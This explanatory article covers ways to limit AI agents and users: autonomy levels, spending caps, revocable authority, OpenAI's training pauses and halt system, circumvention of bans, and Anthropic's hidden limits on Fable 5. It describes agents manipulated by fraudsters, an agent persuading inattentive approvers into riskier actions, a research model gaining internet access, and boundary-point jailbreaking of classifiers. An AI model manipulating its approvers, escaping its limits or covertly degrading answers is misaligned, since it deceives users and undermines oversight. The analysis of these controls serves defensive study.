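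## How can an AI agent's autonomy be cut without switching it off?

A business can leave an AI agent running but take away some of its tools, cap its spending or make it ask a person before it acts. If a shop's refund agent starts paying fraudsters, for example, the shop can let it keep answering customers while employees approve the larger refunds. The individual limits are familiar from computer security and accounting. Recent proposals for combining them and deciding when to tighten or relax them are mostly untested.

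### What an agent can do and what it may do unasked

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes an agent's agency, which is its capacity to intend and carry out actions, from its autonomy, which is the extent to which its developer designed it to operate without user involvement. Agency depends on the agent's tools. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy, while one that can search the web, send email and edit files but checks each step with its user has high agency and low autonomy.

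"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" defines five levels by the user's role. The table applies them to a shop's refund agent, with an employee as the user.

| Level | User's role | How the refund agent works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Looks up orders when the employee asks, and the employee decides and pays |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the work with the employee, who can take over any case |
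| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work but asks the employee for advice along the way |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone, except when it gets stuck or needs approval for a large refund |
| 5 | Observer | Does everything, while the employee can only read the log or press an emergency off-switch |

At level 5, the employee can only respond by switching the agent off. A shop that wants a milder option has to build it in beforehand.

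*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) also divides agency into five levels. At the lowest, an agent can only reason about material it receives. Higher levels add safe internal tools, read-only access to outside sources, changes that are easy to reverse (such as saving a draft) and changes that are hard to reverse (such as making a payment).

Safin and Balta argue that an agent with more autonomy should have less agency, because people get fewer chances to correct its mistakes. An agent that only reads new laws and posts summaries could work unsupervised, while one that changes official records should wait for an official's command. The argument is plausible, but they support it with two worked examples rather than measurements of how often agents make mistakes.

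### Certificates for autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose that a third party, such as a government agency or a nonprofit evaluator, issue autonomy certificates. A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays at or below that level, and the certifier would run its own tests. For example, a developer who later gave a certified refund agent a tool for editing customers' addresses would have to renew the certificate.

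To find an agent's level, the certifier could first run it on a set of tasks without help. If it reached the required success rate, it would count as level 5. Otherwise a person would start answering its requests for approval, then give it advice, and so on until it reached that rate. The least help it needed would determine its level.

In this test, an agent may fail without help because it is waiting for approval, as its developer intended, or because it isn't good enough at the task. The success rate is low in both cases, but only the first agent has a limit on its autonomy, so certifiers would need to check the records of what the agent asked for.

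An agent's autonomy level is also an incomplete guide to its risk. Feng and colleagues point out that a level 4 agent that can earn money on its own after one simple approval may be about as dangerous as a level 5 agent that needs no approval. They have not tried out either the certificates or the test.

### Limits on a refund agent

Suppose the shop's agent may issue 200 refunds a day, each up to $500. If it malfunctions or a fraudster manipulates it, the shop can lose $100,000 a day. The table shows how different limits change that figure.

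| Limit | What the agent may do | Most it can pay out in a day |
|---|---|---|
| None of those below | Issue 200 refunds of up to $500 | $100,000 |
| Rate cap | Issue 100 refunds of up to $500 | $50,000 |
| Spending cap | Issue 200 refunds of up to $50 | $10,000 |
| Both caps | Issue 100 refunds of up to $50 | $5,000 |
| Both caps and narrower permissions | Refund only goods that the warehouse has marked as returned | $5,000, or less if few goods come back |
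| Both caps and staged changes | Prepare refunds that the shop pays after 24 hours | $5,000, minus whatever employees cancel in time |
| Approval | Prepare refunds that an employee must approve | $0, unless the employee approves bad refunds |
| Read-only access | Look up orders and draft replies | $0 |
| Suspension | Nothing for now, but it keeps its settings and unfinished work | $0 |
| Revocation | Nothing that requires the login the shop has cancelled | $0, if the login was for the payment system |

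The two caps together cut the largest possible loss by 95 percent, and they may add little work for the shop's staff. Suppose customers are entitled to 80 refunds a day, 70 of them for $50 or less. The agent can still issue those 70, and an employee handles the other ten. At three minutes each, that takes half an hour a day, compared with four hours if the employee had to approve all 80.

Approval also works less well the more often the agent asks for it. Someone who approves hundreds of refunds a day may start rubber-stamping them without reading them. Feng and colleagues worry that an agent with goals of its own could exploit this by gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve riskier actions.

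One way to reduce the number of requests is to let the agent decide when to ask, which Safin and Balta call escalation. They contrast it with a checkpoint, a pause that always happens at the same step. Escalation saves time on easy cases, but an agent that a fraudster has fooled may not ask. A checkpoint for every refund above $50 does not depend on the agent's judgement.

Requiring approval for a payment does not make it reversible. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorised it. Holding a refund in a queue for a day gives the shop time to cancel it, but this helps only if someone checks the queue. Read-only access stops the agent from making bad payments, but it could still reveal one customer's address to another, which nobody can undo.

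Limits on single actions can also miss harmful combinations of actions. A fraudster who wants $500 might get the agent to issue ten refunds of $50, so the shop needs a cap per customer too. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) therefore recommends that the software enforcing the limits keep track of an agent's earlier actions. For example, the software might let an agent send email unless the agent has read confidential files in the same session.

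These limits are most reliable when the payment system enforces them. A fraudster may get the agent to ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions, but a payment system set to reject every refund above $50 will still block a larger one.

### How does an agent lose autonomy and get it back?

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes tying an agent's authority to current evidence that it can use that authority safely. The person or organisation responsible for the agent sets the maximum authority it can have. Software then calculates how much of it the agent gets, using only evidence that is still valid and applies to present conditions.

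Shajari's example is a trading agent whose tests assumed a certain level of market volatility. If a severe disruption hits the market, the tests no longer apply, even though nobody has changed the agent. The software could then lower the agent's trading limits, require a person's approval or restrict it to recommendations. The agent could regain authority, up to the ceiling, if new evidence supported it.

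The refund agent might lose authority when the shop changes its payment provider, or when the share of suspicious refunds rises from 1 to 5 percent. It makes sense to let software lower the cap from $500 to $50 immediately but have an employee decide when to raise it. An unnecessary cut delays some refunds by a few hours, while restoring both old limits too early could cost up to $95,000 more a day. The shop should wait to raise the cap until suspicious refunds are well below 5 percent, or the cap could keep switching back and forth.

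Cutting an agent's authority does not automatically stop actions that the software has already approved. Shajari deals with these by giving each set of limits a version number. Applied to the refund agent, the method works like this:

1. At 10:00 the shop's software authorises a $400 refund under version 41 of the limits and puts it in a queue.
2. At 10:05 the software lowers the cap to $50, which creates version 42.
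3. At 10:06 the payment system reaches the refund, sees the old version number and rejects it.
4. The agent can request the refund again under version 42, but the request now goes to an employee.

Rejecting an action can leave a task half finished. If the agent has already cancelled the customer's replacement order, the customer has neither the replacement nor the money. The shop needs a rule for finishing such tasks, handing them to a person or undoing them. Tallam lists six responses besides allowing or refusing an action: pause it, escalate it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it until some condition is met, or roll it back.

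An agent may also have delegated work to other agents. Under Tallam's rule, each sub-agent must have less authority than the agent that delegated to it and can do only what every agent above it in the chain may do. If the main agent's cap falls to $50, a sub-agent can no longer issue a $100 refund.

The rule limits each chain of delegation separately, so enforcing a daily budget also requires a counter that all the sub-agents share. Suppose the main agent may issue 100 refunds a day of up to $50 each, and it lets three sub-agents issue 90 each. Every sub-agent has less authority than the main agent, but together they could pay out $13,500 a day instead of $5,000.

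Both proposals have had limited tests. Shajari ran scenarios with a simulated trading broker, in which the software narrowed and restored authority and rejected outdated orders. Tallam tested only the decision-making component. It calculated delegated authority correctly in every trial and took less than ten microseconds per decision, so speed should not be an obstacle. Neither test shows how well the limits would contain a real agent that makes unexpected mistakes or that an attacker tries to manipulate.

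### Can sanctions deter an agent without memory?

*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) adapts graduated sanctions, one of Ostrom's design principles, to AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. An agent that breaks the rules first gets a warning, then a rate limit, then a suspension of some privileges, and finally a ban. More serious violations count more toward these sanctions.

A penalty deters an agent only if the agent remembers it, expects another one and prefers to avoid it. Many agents keep no memory between sessions, so an agent warned on Monday may repeat the violation on Tuesday. A ban may also have little effect if the agent's operator, the person or company running it, can register it again under a new name. Johnson concludes that sanctions for such agents have to contain the damage. A rate limit, for example, slows down a harmful agent whether or not the agent knows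 about it.

An operator could give the agent a kind of memory by adding its record of violations to its instructions each day. Johnson's system lets agents and operators look up their current sanctions for this purpose. The agent might then behave better, but perhaps only because it follows instructions, not because it fears a ban.

Operators do remember penalties and can lose money. At the higher steps, Johnson's system notifies the operator, who can pause and repair the agent. A shop that has to pay for its agent's bad refunds also has good reason to cap refunds at $50 before anything goes wrong.

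This requires knowing who the operator is. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current technical standards can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it. It proposes a registry that links each agent to a responsible person or company. Courts may settle part of the question of legal responsibility first. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, including the one on Hugging Face. The state accuses the company of developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

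Some agents break rules because of a software fault, and punishing them achieves nothing. Johnson would quarantine these agents, which reduces their influence and sends their contributions to a low-priority queue without adding to their record. If the operator does not repair the agent in time, the normal sanctions apply. Johnson treats random errors as a sign of malfunction and systematic bias as a sign of bad intent. A consistent bug, such as reading every price in the wrong currency, could therefore look like bad intent.

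Johnson simulated the knowledge base with 100 agents, but the simulation never used the sanctions. Its favourable results are about how agents vote on contributions, so they provide no evidence that graduated sanctions work on AI agents.

### OpenAI's pauses and halt system

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the newest models it meant to release for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

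Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI restored work in stages, keeping many jobs paused until it had moved them to more secure environments and giving priority to safety and alignment research. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Classifiers check a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word), and automated investigators examine anything suspicious. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

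Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the new rules for pausing a run. The monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the run immediately.

A second pause followed within weeks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, which limits what the models can do while letting training continue. OpenAI also has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

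The 35 seconds the system needs to stop an agent begin only when someone gives the order. Under the rules from August, up to an hour could pass between detection and that decision. An agent that took one action per second could take 3,600 actions in that hour and another 35 before it was stopped. OpenAI needed four days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own test, so faster detection would have helped more than a faster switch. Permanent limits, such as no internet access or a cap on refunds, also protect people before anyone notices a problem.

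### Amazon's attempt to ban a shopping agent

A website can also restrict agents that other companies run. Amazon tried to completely exclude the assistant in Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. When a user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, it sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

Amazon told Perplexity before and after Comet's release that the assistant had no permission to use Amazon's store. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it set up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update to evade it within 24 hours.

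Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a federal judge barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's protected systems and ordered it to destroy the data it had obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that an appeals court suspended the ban before it took effect.

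The appeals court cancelled the ban on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that the user accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers do not communicate directly with Amazon's. Smith added that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. The court also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon's.

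The ruling applies the hacking laws only to the facts of this case and leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its customer terms of service. The court let the ruling stand on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also begun to block Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta had said earlier that Muse could use login details from secure storage without seeing them. In late September the Perplexity case was back in the lower court, and no order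 kept Comet out of Amazon's store.

Amazon could instead limit agents partially, by letting them search for products and fill a basket but requiring the customer to confirm each purchase, or by capping how much they spend. Amazon has to recognise agents to apply such rules only to them. Perplexity chose not to have its assistant signal to Amazon when a user had activated it.

The same signal would let Amazon block the assistant completely, so Perplexity has little reason to send it while Amazon wants a ban. Amazon launched its own AI agent products in 2025, which gives it a commercial interest in keeping rival agents out. If Amazon committed to letting identified agents use part of the store, Perplexity would have a reason to cooperate. Without that commitment, Amazon could still enforce its terms against customers who use unauthorised agents. That would penalise the person who sent the agent,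 but that person could lose an Amazon account because of the browser they used.

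## How do people get around limits and bans?

People respond to limits and bans in four main ways: they move elsewhere, disguise their content or identity, use a substitute, or spread their activity over many accounts. The table compares the reasons for each response when a platform demotes someone who promotes extreme diets and when it bans them.

| Response | Example | Incentive after demotion | Incentive after a ban |
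|---|---|---|---|
| Moving elsewhere | The author starts again on another site | Weak, because the author keeps the account and its followers | Strong |
| Disguise | The author calls fasting "gardening", or returns under a new name | Strong for wording, weak for identity | Strong for both |
| Using a substitute | Followers read someone else who gives the same advice | Weak, because they can still find the original author | Strong |
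| Spreading activity | The author posts from ten accounts | Strong if the platform limits each account separately | Strong if the platform can't link the accounts |

A reach limit should therefore cause less migration and substitution than a ban, but not necessarily less disguise. An author who learns that the platform demotes posts about fasting can try to win back readers by avoiding the word.

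A hidden limit can delay all four responses, because people don't try to get around a limit they don't know about. The delay ends when the author notices a drop in views or looks for the post from another account. Professional spammers, who track their results closely, will probably notice sooner than ordinary users.

### Do banned influencers keep their audience?

Most of an influencer's audience does not seem to follow them after a ban. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter* (Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues, 2021) analysed over 49 million tweets from the six months before and after Twitter permanently banned each of three far-right figures, Alex Jones, Milo Yiannopoulos and Owen Benjamin. Tweets about the three men fell by an average of 92 percent, although critics of such bans had predicted a "Streisand effect", in which trying to suppress something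 draws more attention to it.

Twitter quickly banned any new accounts that such people opened under their real names. They could have returned under false names, but their followers would have had trouble finding them.

The three men's supporters also tweeted about 13 percent less. They may have lost interest or spent more time on other sites, but Twitter data alone cannot show which. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) studied 165 bans of 101 influencers using Google searches and Wikipedia page views rather than data from a single platform. After 12 months, the bans had reduced attention by an estimated 63 percent on Google and 43 percent on Wikipedia. However, fans who already know where to find an influencer don't need to search, so these measures could miss a small but committed audience elsewhere.

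Temporary bans had similar effects to permanent ones. If that result holds up, a platform could get much of the benefit of a ban while letting the person return.

### What happens when a whole community moves?

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) followed two Reddit forums, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, to websites that their leaders had set up. r/Incels was a forum for "involuntary celibates", men who believed that their looks doomed them to rejection by women.

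The history of r/The_Donald suggests that a reach limit provokes less migration than a ban. After Reddit quarantined the forum in June 2019, its moderators created a backup website, but most members moved there only in February 2020, when Reddit stopped them from posting. The delay gave the moderators time to advertise the new site.

Advance notice caused a similar problem at Facebook in 2019. According to *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022), the company announced that it would remove two far-right influencers before doing so, and the influencers used the delay to direct followers to other platforms.

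Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared the 120 days before each forum moved to a new site with the 120 days after. The number of people posting fell from about 80,000 to 38,500 for The_Donald and from about 18,100 to 2,300 for Incels.

The effect on the number of posts is less clear. The researchers estimated that daily posts immediately fell by 55 percent for The_Donald and 73 percent for Incels, relative to their averages before the move. But posting then grew. The study's totals imply that over the full 120 days, The_Donald's new site had only about 10 percent fewer posts than its Reddit forum had, and the Incels site had about 15 percent more. The protests after the killing of George Floyd in May 2020 probably contributed to the growth on The_Donald's site.

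The researchers also used Google's Perspective classifier to measure toxicity in posts that mentioned each community's usual targets, such as leftists or women. When The_Donald moved, the share of these posts that were toxic rose by 42 percent. Incels showed no significant change.

### Why can hostility rise as reach falls?

A community that leaves a large platform loses the search results and recommendations that brought it casual readers. The people who follow it to a new site tend to be the most committed, so the average post can become more hostile even if nobody's behaviour changes.

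Suppose a forum has 80 casual members who each write 10 posts a month, of which 2 percent are hostile, and 20 core members who each write 50, of which 10 percent are hostile. The platform bans the forum, and only 10 casual members and 15 core members move to the forum's new site.

| Situation | Posts per month | Hostile posts | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 1,800 | 116 | 6% |
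| After the move, if nobody changes | 850 | 77 | 9% |
| After the move, if 13% of core members' posts are hostile | 850 | About 100 | 12% |

In both cases, the forum is smaller after the move and produces fewer hostile posts in total, but a visitor would find it more hostile. The total would exceed the original 116 only if more than about 15 percent of the core members' posts were hostile.

A study republished by HackerNoon found that a hate forum's activity fell by about half after a campaign disrupted it. Roughly 87 percent of casual users left, but half of the core members remained engaged.

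Differences in who moved only partly explain what happened to The_Donald after it left Reddit. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues identified 8,651 people who used the same name on Reddit and the new site. They typically posted less after the move, but among those who had written toxic posts on both sites, the toxic share of posts rose by about 32 percent. The researchers suggest that the loss of Reddit's moderation caused the increase. People who changed their names might have behaved differently.

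Because The_Donald's posts fell by only about a tenth over the whole period, an 11 percent rise in the toxic share would have been enough to keep the number of toxic posts the same. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues didn't count readers, so their study cannot show how much the audience for those posts shrank. They also caution that nobody knows how such changes affect harm offline.

Their results suggest that a platform that will eventually ban a community should do it early. A ban slows recruitment, so a community that has had less time to grow takes fewer people with it.

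A ban may also make people more committed to the site they move to. *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023) compared 15 million posts on Gettr, an alternative to Twitter, with 12 million tweets. Gettr users whom Twitter had banned were more likely to stay on Gettr than those who could still use both sites, although the two groups posted similar content. A reach limit lets people keep their accounts, so it should have less of this effect.

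### Returning in disguise

Some banned people come back to the same platform. *How can we combat online misinformation?* describes "minion accounts", which appear after a ban and are clearly associated with the banned leader. Communities can also regroup. After Reddit banned r/Incels, an older forum called r/Braincels reportedly became popular, until Reddit banned that too.

A code word that a classifier doesn't recognise may also be unfamiliar to the people the author wants to reach. Thomas and Wahedi (2023), in *Disrupting hate*, tested whether hate organisations could overcome this difficulty on Facebook. In six operations, Facebook removed several hundred core members of an organisation at once. Anyone who returned had to change their language and behaviour to avoid detection, and they had no known accounts left to help them find one another.

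Thomas and Wahedi, who worked for Meta, tracked 26,359 people who had seen or interacted with the organisations' content. Each operation took place once investigators had gathered enough evidence, regardless of what the audience was doing, so the researchers could compare people whose organisation had already lost its leaders with people whose organisation had not.

Audience members viewed an average of 4.9 hateful items per day before the removals and nearly 0.5 fewer afterwards. The fall remained when the researchers excluded content by the removed members, so the audience had not simply replaced it with hateful content from other sources on Facebook. The people who had viewed the organisations' content most saw and wrote more hateful content at first, but this reversed within two months.

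This is good evidence that the organisations did not quickly rebuild their audience on Facebook, although it comes from only six operations. The researchers could not see what people did on other platforms. They identified hateful content mainly with Facebook's own classifier and checked the results against a list of known slurs and phrases, but both could have missed posts that used new code words.

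Spreading activity over many accounts works best against per-account limits. If an AI developer caps accounts at 100 requests an hour, someone with 20 accounts can send 2,000. Identity checks make extra accounts harder to get, and a shared cap on accounts with the same payment card makes them less useful. People also try to get past AI safeguards by disguising what they are asking for, which is one reason developers monitor whole accounts as well as single requests.

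### Twitter after the Capitol attack

Twitter removed about 70,000 accounts after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter*, used a panel of more than 500,000 users to study what followed. Twitter removed 1,361 people in the panel, or 0.25 percent, but they had shared nearly a quarter of the panel's misinformation, according to Research Career's *De-platform effect checked*.

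Misinformation on Twitter fell sharply after the removals. Part of the fall came directly from the loss of the removed accounts, but their followers also shared less misinformation. Many other people who had spread misinformation left voluntarily, including followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory.

Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol*, explain that McCabe and colleagues could not reliably estimate how much of the drop in misinformation on Twitter the account removals caused, because the attack and the intense news coverage could also have changed what people shared. Manoel Horta Ribeiro told Miller and Hendrix that an increase in misinformation on other platforms might have offset the drop.

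Users did not leave Twitter en masse, however. Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, followed 1,778 accounts whose owners had answered a political survey, and 1,335 were still active in April 2022. Only conservative-leaning users were significantly less likely to remain, and the data do not show whether those who left moved to another site or just stopped posting.

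Parler, a social network popular with Trump supporters, was offline from 11 January to 25 February 2021. Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023) analysed browsing data from 112,705 Americans in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media*. They found that Parler users' overall activity on fringe social media did not fall, and that rival sites such as Gab and Rumble grew.

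The difference from Reddit may be that Parler's users could switch to similar sites, while members of The_Donald had to give up the reach of a huge platform. The type of community may matter too, since Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023) found in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* that conspiracy communities withstand bans better than others.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

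People can also respond to a ban on an AI model by switching to a similar one or trying to reach the banned model from another location. An early test came on 1 April 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The ban ended about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to them.

Later that month, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) reported in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* that the output of Italian programmers had fallen by about 50 percent in the first two working days and then recovered. That figure referred only to the daily chance that a programmer who listed an employer or other organisation would release a version of some software, which fell by about 1.2 percentage points from an average of 2.4 percent. Broader measures of output did not change significantly.

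The economists have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). They compared over 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain during the four working days before the ban and the four after it. This time they found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of output, although Italians resolved fewer reported problems in their software.

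In the first two working days after Italy's ChatGPT ban, less experienced Italian programmers were about 10 percent more likely to produce something, and the effect then shrank. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT may have been slowing these programmers down with its mistakes or distracting them.

Both versions found a rise in efforts to get around the block. One method is a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day, Italian searches about VPNs rose by 52.2 points relative to an estimate based on other EU countries, and the average rise over the week was 20.6 points. Google reports searches on a relative scale, so these points are not percentages of all Italian searches.

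Some people also used Tor, a network that hides where its users are. The number of Italians connecting through Tor's unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 9 percent over the week, while ordinary use of Tor barely changed.

These figures show that people looked for ways around the ban, but not how many succeeded in reaching ChatGPT. Programmers' stable output doesn't show this either, because they could have bypassed the block, switched to tools such as GitHub Copilot, which remained available, or never depended on ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many employers prohibit VPNs and Tor on work devices. A national block may therefore restrict employees who follow company rules more than people using home computers.

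### Switching to another AI model

A VPN doesn't help when a developer withdraws a model worldwide, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, so people need a different model. Open-weight models are the hardest substitutes to control because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones depend on the tests used. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one capability index and finds that the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compares the models on 17 benchmarks and separates benchmarks with public questions from those with private ones.

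| Basis of the estimate | How far open models trail |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| General assessment in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* | 6 to 18 months |

The longer gap on private benchmarks may be more realistic, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. An open-weight model would have matched April's Claude Mythos Preview in about August by Epoch AI's average, or would do so between December 2026 and February 2027 by the private benchmarks.

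All these estimates cover general capability, so the gap in a particular skill, such as hacking, could be longer or shorter. An October report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that the model GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes into working exploits before users received the update. People can therefore already use some risky capabilities without any developer's approval.

A limit on one model protects people only while comparable capability is unavailable elsewhere. Suppose a developer withdraws a model that attackers were using. If a share m of them switch to a substitute that is s times as effective for their purpose, the share of harm that the withdrawal prevents is roughly:

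1 − m × s

If 90 percent of attackers switch to a substitute that is 30 percent as effective, the withdrawal prevents 73 percent of the harm. If a new open-weight model raises the substitute's effectiveness to 80 percent, the withdrawal prevents only 28 percent, even though legitimate users still cannot use the original model. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could also find the flaws in the Amazon report on Fable 5, a substitute would be almost as effective as the original at finding them.

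Switching models takes effort, so a limit can still stop people who won't look for another one. It is less likely to stop a well-funded group that can run an open-weight model on its own computers.

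## Who is wrongly restricted, and are they told?

A hidden limit is harder to evade, but people restricted by mistake can't complain about it if they don't know it exists. EU law now requires platforms to tell most users about demotions of their posts. Users of AI models have no clear equivalent, so they depend on what each developer chooses to disclose.

### Why is a hidden limit harder to contest?

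People usually notice a removal even if the platform tries to conceal it. Leerssen (2023) explains in *An end to shadow banning?* that all views, likes and replies stop at once, and the author can check by logging out or asking a friend to look for the post. A demotion is harder to notice because the post still gets some views, and views vary anyway. If an author's views fall from the usual 1,000 to 600, the platform may have demoted the post, followers may have lost interest or turned to other posts, or the platform may have changed its ranking for everyone.

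Researchers can detect some hidden limits. Tools such as Shadowban.eu tested whether Twitter had dropped an account from its search results. This is fairly easy to test because the account either appears or doesn't. Researchers need ranking data from many users to detect a demotion, and a platform could make detection harder by demoting posts gradually.

Disclosure changed how YouTube creators responded to restrictions. Until 2018, they usually could not tell which of their videos YouTube had excluded from advertising revenue. Once YouTube told them, creators criticised its decisions as inconsistent and discriminatory, and some moved to other platforms or asked viewers for donations.

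Leerssen also points out that platforms often demote posts that may not break any rule. Users are therefore least able to challenge the platforms' most debatable decisions.

Platforms defend secrecy with an argument from computer security. Suppose a spam message contains ten phrases, and a classifier flags it because of one of them. If the platform announces every block, the spammer can test half of the remaining phrases at a time and find the cause in at most four attempts. If the platform silently demotes the message instead, the spammer sees only a view count after each test, and it might have fallen for another reason.

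Leerssen accepts that this conflict exists but doubts that platforms need as much secrecy as they claim. Outsiders cannot check that claim, and secrecy also protects companies from bad publicity. Facebook, for example, secretly exempted high-profile accounts from routine moderation to avoid mistakes that might cause a scandal.

### Fable 5's hidden limits

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it told users whenever a cybersecurity or biology request went to a weaker model, but it treated requests about building advanced AI differently. According to the original system card, Anthropic's 319-page account of the model's tests and safeguards, the limits on these requests covered "frontier LLM development" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *10th June 2026*). This means work on the most advanced language models, such as building their training systems or designing specialised chips.

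Fable would still answer these requests, but less effectively. Anthropic listed three possible methods:

- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors alter the model's internal activity while it writes an answer.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour by training a small number of parameters.

In the system card, Anthropic disclosed this policy and acknowledged that individual users would not know when it applied to them. According to the essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, Anthropic left the policy out of the launch announcement but listed the other safeguards there and promised to notify users about those. Anthropic also reports that early prototypes of the hidden limits caused repeated reasoning failures. A user who got an answer with faulty reasoning could not have told whether the limit had caused it or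 the model had made an ordinary mistake.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the restriction. Its terms already prohibited people from using Claude to develop competing models, and it worried about speeding up other developers whose safeguards might be weaker.

The original card estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. The version amended on 11 June no longer gives a figure. Limits that affect a small share of overall traffic can still be a heavy burden for a few customers. Suppose 100,000 organisations each send 1,000 requests. The limits would affect 30,000 requests, and if these all came from 100 organisations, those organisations would get weaker answers to 30 percent of their requests. The percentage would be lower if they sent more requests than average.

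*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and that Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling". Anthropic reversed the policy late the next evening, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 and users would be notified, as with cybersecurity and biology requests. A spokesperson said "We made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

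*11th June 2026* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for initially making its safeguards invisible. Anthropic said that people can probe visible safeguards, so it has to make them robust, which takes time. It said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives. When it made the safeguards visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

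The argument that hidden safeguards are harder to probe is plausible. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes boundary-point jailbreaking, a method published by the UK's AI Security Institute that improves a prompt step by step according to whether a classifier flags each version. Hiding the flag removes that signal. But the essay also asks why, if secrecy works better, Anthropic did not use it against hacking, where misuse seems more dangerous.

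The essay's main objection is that users cannot report false positives they don't know about. Anthropic would lose information and a reason to improve its classifier, and could extend the limits without outsiders noticing. AI safety researchers had a further problem, because much of their work resembles the development of advanced models. The essay's author asked many friends in the field, and almost none could tell whether their research would trigger the limits.

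After the reversal, a commenter on the essay described being switched to Opus while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper. Opus's work was good enough that the commenter would not have noticed the switch without being told. The fallback did little harm in that case, but the example also shows how hard a hidden fallback would be to detect.

Whether fewer false positives can make up for secrecy depends on how much harm each one does. Suppose a visible safeguard wrongly flags 1,000 requests and a hidden one only 100. If an answer from Fable is worth 1 and one from Opus 0.8, users lose 0.2 for each visible mistake, or 200 in total. The hidden mistakes would do more harm overall only if each did more than 2 in damage, twice the value of an answer from Fable. A slightly less useful answer would not do that much harm, but a subtle error could if a researcher spent weeks building on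 it.

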